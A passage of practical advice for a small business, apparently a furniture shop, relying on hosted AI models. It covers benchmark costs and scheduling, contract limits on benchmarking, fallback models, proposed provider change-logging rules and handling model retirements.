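Neither method shows whether the answers have become worse. The shop's 450 benchmark cases could show that, but each run costs $45 before scoring, or about $16,400 a year if run daily. A sensible compromise is to run the cheap test every hour and the full benchmark once a week, with an extra run whenever the cheap test raises an alarm. The shop should also check its contract, because six of the nine providers' terms restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

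A fallback model needs the same tests as the main one, and probably its own prompt. Ideally it comes from another provider, since two models on the same servers may fail together. The shop could routinely send a small share of its traffic to the fallback, so staff know it works before they need it.

Customers have the least influence over whether providers tell them about changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would require providers to log changes to prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period, and to repeat safety tests after a large shift in capability. They expect providers to resist because of the extra cost and scrutiny. A large customer may be able to negotiate notice in its contract, but a furniture shop probably can't.

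When a provider announces a model's retirement, the customer should start testing the replacement while the old model is still available. It can run both models on the same live requests and save the old model's replies. After the retirement date, the customer can no longer send new requests to the old model.
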